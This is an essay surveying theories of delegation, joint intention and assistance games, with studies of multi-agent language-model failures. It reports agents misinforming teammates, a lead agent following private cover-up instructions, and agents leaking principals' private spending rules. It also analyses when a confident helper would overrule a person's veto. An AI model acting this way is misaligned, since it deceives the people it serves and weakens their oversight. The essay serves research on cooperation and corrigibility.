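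In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi rejected the obvious complaint that the filter makes all help selfish. He had himself used the phrase "self-interested goal adoption" in 1995, but he replied that being self-motivated doesn't mean being selfish. For example, a nurse may want her patient to recover and have no further reason for wanting it. She adopts his goal of walking again because it serves a goal of her own, which is his recovery.

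The reply succeeds, but it makes the rule less informative than it seemed. If any standing concern for other people counts as a goal the agent already has, the rule fits any act of help, much as Luck and d'Inverno's rule did. It is more informative about machines, because a programmer can check whether the code requires a new goal to serve an old one or pursues whatever goal arrives with the request. Castelfranchi put goals that somebody writes into an agent in a separate category, because the agent has no real choice about them and therefore doesn't adopt them.

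The rule can't account for an agent's first goals, since there would be no earlier goals for them to serve. Castelfranchi thought these could come from evolution or a designer. He also thought agents could learn new ultimate goals, for example when they come to want something for itself that they first wanted as a means.

A more serious weakness is that the filter relies on the agent's beliefs about what serves its goals, and these may be false. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of two chapters of Conte and Castelfranchi's book *Cognitive and Social Action*, distinguishes an agent's interests from its beliefs about them. Its interests are the states of the world that would in fact favour its goals. One agent can therefore lead another to adopt a goal that does not serve the second agent's interests. If a thief convinces Ana's software that she wants her refunds paid into a new account,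 his request can pass both halves of the filter, and the software then adopts his goal because it believes that doing so helps Ana.

### Counting on someone and agreeing with them

Delegation doesn't always need the other agent's consent. Suppose Ana wants the meeting room in Milan to be warm by ten on Friday, and she knows that Bruno turns on the heating whenever he gets in. She does nothing and counts on him. Falcone and Castelfranchi called this weak delegation, and it requires six things of Ana:

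- She has the goal that the room is warm by ten.
- She believes that Bruno is able to turn on the heating.
- She believes that he will do it in time and, since he has a mind, that he intends to.
- She prefers to have it done through him.
- She has the goal that it happens through him.
- She has the goal of not doing it herself, for as long as she is counting on him.

The first four conditions describe her trust in Bruno, and the last two describe her decision to rely on him. Bruno needn't know about either. Because of the last condition, Ana doesn't take an earlier train to see to the heating. If Bruno is ill, her room will be cold, and she will have no grounds for complaint because he never promised her anything.

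Strict delegation rests on an agreement. When Ana asks her software for a ticket, she has the goal of holding one, believes that the software can get it and prefers to get it that way, while the software believes that it is able to. Once they have agreed, they mutually believe all of this. Each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. They also mutually believe that:

- Ana expects the ticket in time.
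- She has the goal of getting it through the software and of not buying it herself.
- The software has committed itself to her to get it.
- The software believes that the ticket is her goal.
- The software intends to get it for her.

These conditions are demanding for a booking program, but most of them are useful. Since both sides know that Ana won't buy the ticket herself, she is unlikely to end up with two tickets or none. Since the software has committed itself, she can complain if nothing arrives. The mutual beliefs are harder to defend in full, because each side must hold an endless series of beliefs about what the other believes, and people and programs presumably make do with a confirmation message. Theorists of joint intention question instead whether individual beliefs and commitments can ever amount to acting together.

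The rule-based script fits neither definition. Ana's message triggers the script, so she does more than wait for it to act, but the script can't agree to anything.

### How much the helper decides

Ana's wording affects how much the software has to work out. In closed delegation, she specifies every action, such as submitting a particular form for a particular train with a particular card. In open delegation, she leaves some of this to the software. She might name only a result, such as being in Milan by ten, or an abstract action, such as arranging her travel. She might also leave open whether to act at all, as in "move me to a later train if necessary", where the software has to decide what counts as necessary.

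An open request always involves some mental work, because the helper must at least search for a plan and may have to choose between several. Falcone and Castelfranchi thought that even a closed request leaves something open, since an agent has to monitor and adjust its own actions. Ana must also decide whether to check the result herself, leave that to the software, ask a third agent or not have it checked.

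Ana and her software may disagree about how open a request was. She may have meant only the 7:10 train, while the software took the time as a rough guide to when she wanted to leave. Open delegation can also produce a plan that nobody knows in full. Ana doesn't know how the software found the seat, and the software doesn't know what the meeting is for. Falcone and Castelfranchi saw this as the basis of truly distributed plans, in which at least one agent knows each part.

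They used these distinctions to separate several kinds of autonomy. A helper with executive autonomy decides only how to carry out a plan it is given. With planning autonomy it chooses its own plan for a given goal, and with goal autonomy it may have or find goals of its own. None of these is the same as self-sufficiency, since Ana's software may plan the whole journey and still depend on her for a payment card.

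Castelfranchi insisted that autonomy is always autonomy from something, with regard to some goal and in some context. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) added that belonging to an organisation can both reduce and increase an agent's autonomy. Ana's employer limits what she may spend on trains, but it also gives her the money to travel.

The theory of delegation leaves out the helper with the most use for the double filter, one that would rather be doing something else. Castelfranchi regarded goal autonomy as the complete form of autonomy, and he designed the filter to protect it. But when he and Falcone analysed delegation in 1999, they set aside any goals the helper might have of its own. The conflicts they studied come from a helper that wants to do more for Ana than she asked.

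### Cooperation that nobody intends

Much cooperation happens without anybody deciding on it, which looks like a problem for a theory built on individual decisions. In *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, Castelfranchi and Conte (1992) had begun by criticising the opposite mistake, a "hypercognitive" picture in which agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs and social relations exist only in people's minds. They distinguished four kinds of cooperation and illustrated three of them with a story about vandals in an art gallery.

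Two vandals independently set out to destroy the same painting. A guard stops one, and while he is busy with her, the other tears the canvas. Castelfranchi and Conte called this accidental cooperation. Each vandal needed the other's action and got what she wanted, but neither knew it. The cooperation would have been intentional if both had known that they depended on each other and each had wanted both actions to happen.

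In an extended version of the example, a collector owns other works by the same painter, which will rise in value if this one is destroyed. She gets one vandal to distract the guard and the other to tear the canvas, each in return for some benefit. Neither needs to know about the other, because the whole plan exists only in the collector's mind. Castelfranchi and Conte called this "out-designed" cooperation and thought it typical of organisations, where people fill roles that somebody else designed.

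In functional cooperation, selection takes the place of the collector. For example, producers want to sell their goods, and consumers want useful goods and avoid bad ones, so the producers who make better goods sell more and the general quality rises. Nobody needs to have aimed at that result, but it isn't an accident, because it helps the behaviour that caused it to continue. Castelfranchi and Conte contrasted this with a gazelle that runs away when it hears one lion roar to another. The roar saves the gazelle's life, but that effect doesn't cause lions to keep roaring.

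This answers the objection by limiting what individual decisions have to explain. They explain why a shopper buys one kettle rather than another. Selection explains why kettles get better, even though no shopper has adopted the goal of improving kettles in general. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* also concedes that cognition, communication and agreement are not enough to model cooperation, even among agents that plan. This answer requires anyone who calls an effect functional to be able to identify the feedback, because otherwise every lucky side effect would count as cooperation.

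The collector's scheme may be the more troubling case for software helpers. Two programs could each run a harmless-looking errand for a person whose plan neither knows. Each would have decided on its own to help, and both errands would have passed the double filter.

### Beliefs and goals in language-model agents

Castelfranchi returned to the vocabulary of beliefs and goals after language models had changed how people built agents. *The Cognitive Hourglass* (Ricci, Mariani et al., 2024), which he co-wrote, criticised the many engineers who now got agent-like behaviour from prompts and treated the older concepts as unnecessary. The paper called this attitude eliminativism and argued against it with an analogy from chemistry. Chemical bonds depend on physics, but no chemist would discard the laws of bonding and think only in terms of physics.

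The argument is mainly about the people who build and use agents. People think about what an agent wants, believes and plans to do, whereas a language model takes prompts and examples. Without a shared level of description, engineers struggle to build large systems out of simpler parts, and users struggle to understand or control their agents. Agents that work together also need to attribute beliefs and goals to one another.

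The hourglass comes from the design of the internet, where a single protocol connects many applications to many kinds of network. Ricci and colleagues wanted a similarly narrow layer between people and the technology an agent is built with. They suggested it handle wishes, "hows" (plans), constraints, "whys" (explanations) and "whats" (facts or beliefs). Ana's wish would be to hold a seat on Friday's 7:10 train, and her employer's fare limit would be a constraint. The agent would reply with a plan to try a reseller, explain that the railway's website is down, and report how many seats are left. She could communicate in the same way with a language model or a 1990s planning program.

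Ricci and colleagues proposed the layer as a topic for research and did not build it. They left open which concepts belong in it and how to connect them to the way the underlying systems work. They make a strong case that people need the vocabulary, but this doesn't show that anything inside a language model corresponds to it. The comparison with chemistry is weakest here, because chemists can explain bonds in terms of physics, and Ricci and colleagues don't give a comparable explanation of how a language model holds a belief or adopts a goal.

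The double filter is also harder to find in a language model than in the agents Castelfranchi had in mind. Ana's request, her employer's rules and the contents of a web page all reach the model as parts of one text, which doesn't by itself separate what the model should learn from what it should pursue. A designer who wants that separation has to add it. Ricci and colleagues mention one way, a "generative BDI" architecture, which keeps the belief-desire-intention cycle and uses generative AI for some of its steps.

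If such an agent kept its beliefs and goals in explicit records, Ana could test directly whether it had adopted her goal by deleting the record that she wants to go to Milan and seeing whether the goal of buying the ticket disappeared too. With a language model that has no such records, she could only tell it that the meeting was cancelled and watch what it did.

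## The view that joint intention comes first

Castelfranchi built cooperation out of separate decisions to help. Other theorists thought no collection of such decisions would be enough. Suppose Ana and Bruno each intend to give Friday's pitch together, and each knows that the other does. These theorists would not yet call them a team, because either could stop without telling the other.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but nobody would call that teamwork. A convoy seems to act like a single agent with goals of its own. The paper tries to explain the difference using only the beliefs and goals of the individual drivers.

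### Two good intentions and a convoy

In a version of their example, Bruno drives ahead to show Ana the way, and she follows in a hired car until she recognises the route to her hotel. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this.

If Bruno realises that he doesn't know where the hotel is, he has to give up leading Ana there, and the arrangement doesn't stop him from speeding off. If Ana recognises her street, she can pull over and leave Bruno looking for her in his mirror.

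The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens and both drivers are considerate. When Bruno makes an unexpected turn, Ana may conclude that he is lost and make other plans. When she stops with a flat tyre, he may conclude that she knows the way and drive on. Even if he would stop for her, she may not know that and may keep driving on the flat tyre. The drivers need a rule that neither leaves without telling the other.

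### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues started from a single agent's commitment. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal isn't yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes the goal has been reached, never will be, or the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

For two agents x and y with a goal p and a reason q, they defined a joint persistent goal roughly as follows, where MB stands for mutual belief:

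JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(not p) and MG(p) and [WMG(p) until MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(not q)]

This contains three conditions:

- Both agents mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true (MG, a mutual goal).
- They mutually believe that each has p as at least a weak goal (WMG). This lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that it will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

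Bruno has a weak goal if he is still pursuing p in the ordinary way, or if he believes p has been achieved or is impossible and wants Ana to know it too. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) also covers the case where he believes p has become irrelevant.

The weak goal is needed because Bruno can't keep trying to do something he thinks is impossible. If the definition required both drivers to keep the ordinary goal until they agreed to stop, they would no longer meet it once one of them privately discovered that the goal was impossible. With the weak goal, when Bruno discovers that he can't find the hotel, his commitment to leading Ana there becomes a commitment to telling her. Ana can't abandon the convoy just because she suspects that he has.

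This duty would also have helped Ana's booking agent when her meeting was cancelled. Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption does not require her to tell the agent about the cancellation, but she would have to tell it if they had a joint persistent goal with the meeting as the reason for it.

Levesque and colleagues assumed that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, which may not hold if Bruno's phone is dead. They suggested that q could include an expiry date, so that a commitment could end without agreement about p. Keeping each other informed also takes effort, but Cohen and Levesque thought agents would accept this because a team lets them share the work despite certain failures and misunderstandings.

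### Incomplete plans and helping a partner

Most joint work, unlike driving in a convoy, starts before anyone knows how to do it. Grosz and Kraus (1996) addressed this in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* with a revised theory of SharedPlans. The original theory, by Grosz and Candace Sidner, avoided any special kind of group intention, but it didn't explain why partners would stay committed to their joint activity. It also dealt poorly with partners who knew only part of what to do.

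In the revised theory, Ana and Bruno can have a partial SharedPlan for the pitch when she has agreed to prepare the figures and he has agreed to write the text, even if they haven't decided who will speak or where to get a projector. They need to be committed to the pitch and have a way of filling these gaps. The partial plan becomes a full one once they have filled them all.

Grosz and Kraus also distinguished intending to do something from intending that something be the case. Ana intends to prepare the figures, which commits her to preparing them and requires her to believe that she can. She also intends that Bruno's text be finished, though she couldn't write it herself. This intention commits her to helping where she can, such as by sending him the client's brief, and to not lending out the laptop he needs.

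Michael Bratman, whose work on individual planning underlies the belief-desire-intention model, described shared cooperative activity in 1992. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. For example, Ana might present a pitch while Bruno changes the slides. If she speeds up, he changes them faster. Both want to give the pitch together, and if she loses her place, he prompts her.

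Bratman also required their subplans to mesh, meaning that it must be possible to carry them all out together. The subplans mesh if Ana plans to speak first and Bruno has no view on the order. But if each plans to speak first and won't give way, the subplans don't mesh, even though both intend to give the pitch.

### Is the booking agent a partner?

One version of Ana's software takes on the goal of getting a seat on the 7:10 train and tries a reseller when the railway's website is down. It is responsive in a limited way, since it can change its plan when she replies to a question. It is committed to getting the ticket for as long as the job runs. If it also reports success, failure and any reason to stop, it meets its side of the requirements for a joint persistent goal.

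An agent that only books Ana's train to Milan has no commitment to anything beyond the booking. If she is about to miss the train because she has the wrong station, an agent that intended her to reach Milan would have a reason to warn her, but the booking agent has already finished its job. It would be closer to a partner if it held her journey as a goal, kept track of her part in it and helped her with that part when it could.

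Partnership is mutual, so Ana would also have to answer the agent's questions, tell it when her plans changed and perhaps approve a payment while she was busy. Most people don't want that relationship with a booking service. Grosz and Kraus's theory allows a group to contract out an action, which describes Ana's arrangement better. Strict delegation already gives her a commitment she can rely on without making the software her partner.

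### Wanting partners to do their share

Castelfranchi agreed that a theory of cooperation must describe the minds of those who cooperate, but he objected that the theories of joint activity mainly described what partners believed about one another and their plan. Ana doesn't only expect Bruno to write the text. She also wants him to write it, and he has committed himself to her. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* argued that such social goals are what really hold joint activity together. Castelfranchi also distinguished social commitment, which one agent has to another, from an individual's commitment to a goal and from the commitment of a group.

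One person can have such goals without any joint intention, as in weak delegation. Castelfranchi therefore saw no need to start with a shared mind or to treat a group as if it had one.

The last objection is weaker against Levesque and colleagues than it might seem. They compared a convoy to a single agent but defined its joint commitment entirely through the states of its members. They also proved that two agents with a joint persistent goal each have that goal individually.

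The complaint about wanting has a good answer in SharedPlans. Ana's intention that Bruno finish his text is an attitude towards his action, and it gives her a reason to help him. Castelfranchi himself cited Grosz and Kraus when he argued that a theory should include goals about what others do and intend.

It is harder to explain how a joint intention commits one partner to the other. Suppose Bruno gets bored and drops the pitch without telling Ana. She would say that he had broken a commitment. But under the definition of a joint persistent goal, they never had a commitment, because the definition requires Bruno's weak goal to last until they agree that it can end. The definition can therefore describe only partners who keep their commitments.

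The philosopher Margaret Gilbert made obligation central. As Bratman (2008) describes her view, people who act together have a joint commitment that entitles each to hold the other accountable, and these obligations need not be moral. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* discusses her view alongside Castelfranchi's social commitments and similar ideas from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. It proposes reconciling obligations with ordinary intentions by looking at how a group forms and revises its plan. If Ana and Bruno have agreed to settle changes together, Bruno shouldn't drop his part on his own. This answer is promising, but it adds a rule about group decisions to the intentions that SharedPlans started with, so Castelfranchi seems right that the intentions alone were not enough.

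### A team that used the theory

The computer scientist Milind Tambe built STEAM, a working system based on joint intentions, and described it in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). His earlier teams of simulated helicopter pilots had failed much as the convoy does. In one run, the team waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed. In another, the commander recognised that the mission was over and flew home without the others.

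In STEAM, the whole team must agree on a team step before starting it, which gives the agents a joint intention to carry it out. They form further joint intentions for its substeps, and the resulting hierarchy resembles a partial SharedPlan. The agents also track what their teammates appear to be doing. If a step becomes unachievable, they form a joint intention to replan. For example, if a scout helicopter is lost, another helicopter can take over its role.

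Tambe didn't make the agents announce everything. In simplified form, an agent sends a message when

probability that teammates don't know × cost of the resulting mistake > cost of the message

In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that the others don't know the mission is over, and leaving them behind would mean a loss of 10, so the expected loss from silence is 3. A message that carries a loss of 1 is worth sending, but one that carries a loss of 5, perhaps because an enemy could intercept it, is not. The duty to inform thus depends on a calculation, for which the agents need reasonable estimates.

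Tambe used STEAM for helicopter attacks, troop transport and simulated football. Teams that chose when to communicate sent far fewer messages than teams that always communicated. His football team came third in the simulation league of the first RoboCup in 1997. That result presumably depended as much on passing and shooting as on joint intentions.

### Failures in teams of language models

Developers now build teams of language models by giving them different roles and letting them exchange messages. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 200 records of seven such systems at work. One of them, ChatDev, which imitates a software company, wrote correct programs for only a third of its tasks.

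Expert annotators read more than 150 of the records and listed the failures they saw. Three of them then labelled the same five records independently and at first barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they revised the definitions, they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets. OpenAI's o1 model, which had reached a kappa of 0.77 against human labels, labelled the rest.

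| Category | Share of failures | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), not following the task (11.0%), not recognising that it is finished (9.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), going off task (7.2%) |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), missing or incomplete checks (6.8%), incorrect checks (6.7%) |

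A duty to inform most obviously covers withholding information, which made up only 1.7% of the failures. A generous count would also include failing to recognise that a task is finished and stopping too early, for a total of about 19%. But an agent can't announce that a goal has been reached if it hasn't noticed, so the duty would probably prevent a much smaller share.

Even the main example of withholding doesn't quite fit. A supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username should be a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. It then reported that the login details were wrong and asked for the right ones, without passing on what it had read. This met the duty to tell its teammate that the step had failed. An intention that the supervisor succeed, as in SharedPlans, would also have given it a reason to explain why.

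Cemri and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a check of ChatDev's programs against the overall task, which raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points. They argued that better models alone would not be enough, because many of the failures came from how people had organised the teams. Their models included GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current teams.

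*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent worked for a different principal and had private files and tools. The principals had the same interests in some scenarios and bargained with each other in others.

One failure closely resembles the convoy. A lead agent on a legal task had three specialists on its team. It asked two of them for help, waited four times and then filed its memo. The specialist holding the expert report was still working, and did not learn that the exchange had closed until it tried to send its assessment. If the lead had been obliged to say "I'm about to file", the specialist would have had a chance to object. The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1, so the score barely reflected the problem. Leads filed with requests outstanding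 more often in larger teams.

Many leads never contacted anyone. In another run of the same legal task, a different lead listed the expert report as "not provided" although a specialist in its directory had it. Agents tended to contact others only when the task named what those others held. The duty to inform can't fix this, because it applies only to agents that already have a joint commitment.

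Informing teammates can also spread a mistake. In a task that required web access, one agent tried its built-in browsing tool twice, was refused, and told the others that it couldn't search, although it could have reached the web through another tool. Under the theory, if its teammates believe such a report, the team mutually believes that the goal is impossible, and the commitment properly ends. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

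A true report does not always help either. In a simulated security incident, an analyst told the lead that the wrong computer had been isolated, and explained why. The lead, which had private instructions to cover something up, refused to change course, and the analyst entered the wrong computer in its own record. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view among agents estimating probabilities.

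Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated labelling and tested each family of models with its own software, so their study is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur or which model causes them.

Their bargaining scenarios also show that the duty to inform has a limit. Buyers' agents routinely revealed their principals' private spending rules to sellers. Partners in a convoy should keep each other informed, but Ana's agent shouldn't tell the railway's sales agent how much she is willing to pay.

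## The view that a helper should have no goals but the person's

Ana has to bargain with Bruno, or rely on his commitment, because he has goals of his own. Some AI researchers would rather build a helper that has none. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) compared this with the economic problem of finding incentives that lead employees to serve their firm. They argued that a machine, unlike an employee, has no desires that its designers didn't give it. If the designers could state exactly what Ana wants, they could program the helper to want the same, so any conflict between her and the helper arises because it lacks information about her.

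This is more plausible for a program with an explicit objective than for a language model, which can pick up habits in training that serve nobody, such as choosing the first option on a menu. It is still clear enough as a design aim. The helper should work out what Ana wants, get her as much of it as possible, and have no other goals.

### Working out a goal from behaviour

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its actions, reversing the usual process of choosing actions to achieve a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people understand one another in this way. In their account, we assume that others act more or less rationally within their constraints, and we ask which goal would make their behaviour likely. The three researchers set out the theory more fully in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

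Suppose Ana's helper knows she is going to Milan on Friday but not why. It considers two possible goals: she has to arrive by ten, which she can do on the 7:10 train but not the 9:10, or she wants the lower fare, which is on the 9:10. Because she usually looks for bargains, the helper gives the early arrival a probability of 40% and the low fare 60%. Then it sees her select the 7:10.

To learn from this, the helper needs to know how likely she was to select the 7:10 under each goal. A common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to

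exp(β × value of the action)

where the value measures how well the action serves the goal, and β measures how reliably Ana picks the better option. Suppose β is 1 and, whichever goal she has, the better train is worth 1.4 more to her than the other. She then picks the better one about 80% of the time, and Bayes' rule gives

P(early arrival | chose 7:10) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

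One click has raised the probability from 40% to 73%. With a β of 2, it would have risen to 92%, and with a β of 0, where Ana chooses at random, it would have stayed at 40%. The helper's conclusion therefore depends on how rational it thinks Ana is. If she clicked the wrong row by accident, a helper with a high β would be very confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Making one agent's reward depend on another's

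Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), extended inverse planning to agents that have goals about each other. In their model,

helper's reward = ρ × the other agent's expected reward − cost of the helper's own action

The number ρ is positive for an agent that helps and negative for one that hinders, and its size shows how much the agent cares. In the maze, moving reduces an agent's reward by 1 and staying still reduces it by 0.1. Suppose a helper that looks only one step ahead could raise the other agent's expected reward by 0.5 by moving. With a ρ of 3, it would gain 1.5 and lose an extra 0.9, so it would move. With a ρ of 1, it would stay still because it would gain only 0.5.

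To test the model, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults videos of a large and a small agent in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. Half of the 24 scenarios also had a boulder. The large agent could push both the boulder and the small agent. The researchers stopped each scenario at four points and asked whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one.

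The inverse planning model's answers had a correlation of 0.83 with the viewers' judgements, compared with 0.77 for a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance to each goal. The gap was wider for helping (0.86 against 0.67) and hindering (0.81 against 0.66). At the end of the full videos, the inverse planning model and the viewers favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios. Ullman and colleagues had chosen this model's parameter ranges to suit the videos, but they gave the rival a greater advantage by fitting it directly to the viewers' answers.

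In one scenario, the large agent pushed the small one a step towards the flower and then went off to the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model's inference was weaker because the small agent had almost arrived and a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also noted that people often help with goals they expect to fail, which the model does not capture well.

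The experiment shows that the formula matches how people recognise help, but not that an agent following it would be a good helper. Such an agent still has an interest of its own, since it weighs Ana's reward against its own costs. If the railway's website were down and ρ were low, it might not try a reseller.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removed this conflict by giving the person and the helper the same reward. They called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has the following parts:

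- A set of states of the world, such as which seats are free and which tickets Ana holds.
- A set of actions for the person and another for the helper. Ana can click or answer a question, and the helper can search, ask or buy.
- A transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state once both have acted.
- A reward function, which scores each state and pair of actions. The score depends on θ, a parameter that describes what the person wants.
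- A probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know.
- A discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Ana knows θ and the helper doesn't, but both receive whatever reward θ assigns. If a question annoys Ana, the annoyance lowers the helper's reward as well as hers. The effort of trying a reseller counts only if it matters to her.

Ana has a reason to teach the helper about θ, because both gain when the helper understands it. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each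 instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

The robot's conclusion from two staples should therefore depend on what she would have made if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. If she makes two staples, the robot should conclude that she values a paperclip at less than 0.50 if she isn't teaching, or less than about 0.45 if she is teaching as well as possible.

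Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that the best pair of strategies assumes perfect coordination in advance, and that nobody can program a person to follow her half. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers a partial answer, in which the two play repeatedly and both learn. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches or exceeds about 63% of what the best pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned. But this guarantee holds only if Ana also learns by the prescribed method.

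### Why uncertainty gives a helper a reason to ask

Uncertainty about θ can also make a helper willing to be stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, propose an action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

Suppose Ana's helper has found a non-refundable ticket. There is a 0.7 probability that the ticket suits her, which would make it worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that it doesn't, which would make it worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Ana reliably vetoes a bad purchase and allows a good one, the helper's other options are worth

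buying at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

letting Ana veto it: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Ana's veto adds 3. Asking her is therefore worthwhile if its drawbacks, including the interruption and the risk that someone else takes the seat while she thinks, total less than 3. If the helper were 95% sure that the ticket suited her, buying would be worth 9 and the veto would add only 0.5, and if it were certain, the veto would add nothing.

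*The Off-Switch Game* proves that a helper never does worse by waiting for a person's decision before acting, if she is perfectly rational and any drawbacks of asking her are ignored. Waiting is strictly better if the helper thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose Ana gives the right answer with probability q, whether the ticket is good or bad. Leaving the decision to her is then worth

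0.7 × q × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 3

If Ana is right 90% of the time, asking her is worth 6 on average, which is 2 more than buying at once. If she is right 70% of the time, asking is worth 4, the same as buying at once. Below 70%, the helper does better to buy without asking. When the stakes are equal on both sides, asking is better only if Ana is right more often than the helper expects to be. A helper that is 95% sure would therefore overrule anyone who is wrong more than one time in 20.

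Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that a helper should sometimes refuse to defer, such as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They assumed that adults make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes deferring look better than in the calculation above. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) called the original assumptions about beliefs and mistakes unrealistic and reworked the analysis.

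The rule is hard to object to in the toddler's case, but the same reasoning makes Ana's veto depend on the helper's opinion of her judgement. A defender can reply that Ana would want a well-informed helper to overrule her when she was confused. She probably would, as long as the helper had good grounds for its confidence.

### When the true goal isn't on the list

The helper's grounds for acting may be bad because it left the person's real goal out of the goals it considered. Bayes' rule multiplies a goal's prior probability by a number that reflects the evidence, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever Ana does. Suppose she takes the 7:10 because a friend travels on it, and the helper never considered that reason. After she chooses that train on three Fridays, the helper's probability that she wants to arrive early has risen from 40% to 98%. When the 7:10 is full, the helper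 may book her on the 6:40 without asking, although she would rather have waited for whichever train her friend took next.

Ana's objections may not help much, because the helper has to interpret them using the goals on its list. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that if a helper is certain of what a person wants, waiting for that person's decision is optimal only if the person never makes mistakes. A helper with the wrong list could therefore become certain of a goal Ana doesn't have and treat her veto as an error.

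The obvious repair is to lengthen the list or reserve some probability for "none of these", so that surprising behaviour makes the helper less certain. Both are good in principle, but a longer list takes more computation, and a helper that gives weight to "none of these" still has to choose an action.

The list also assumes that Ana knows what she wants from the outset, and in the original definition θ never changes. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) simulates users who develop and discover their intentions during a conversation, which is probably closer to how people choose a holiday or write a report. A defender of the definition could say that θ represents deeper preferences Ana has all along, such as a dislike of crowds, and that the conversation is a way to find out what follows from them. The definition would then still apply, but Ana could no longer simply tell the helper what θ is.

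### Houses in Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games mostly used ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, using ten block types (including air). Only the person sees the plan. Both score +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

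PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues improved the results a little by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

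Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the person's plan from acting on that prediction. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the score, but an assistant isn't given the plan or the person's next action. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both, suggest actions and estimate how well things will go. It then simulates sequences of actions and uses the predictions to score them.

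In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house, while the best PPO version built 7%. The builder completed 80% of the house with the assistant and 71% alone, and needed 158 changes to the blocks instead of 200.

The choice of simulated builder strongly affected how well the assistants performed, and the worry about irrational people was justified. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two builders to maximise their score, roughly as a rational person would. These builders finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The assistants that learned from the two rational builders performed worst. The best assistants learned from builders that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play, and these builders finished about 26% in the same time. The recordings came from just five people. Strict rationality is therefore a poor assumption,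 but a designer can replace it with a better model of people and keep the rest of the assistance game.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They made significantly fewer changes with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

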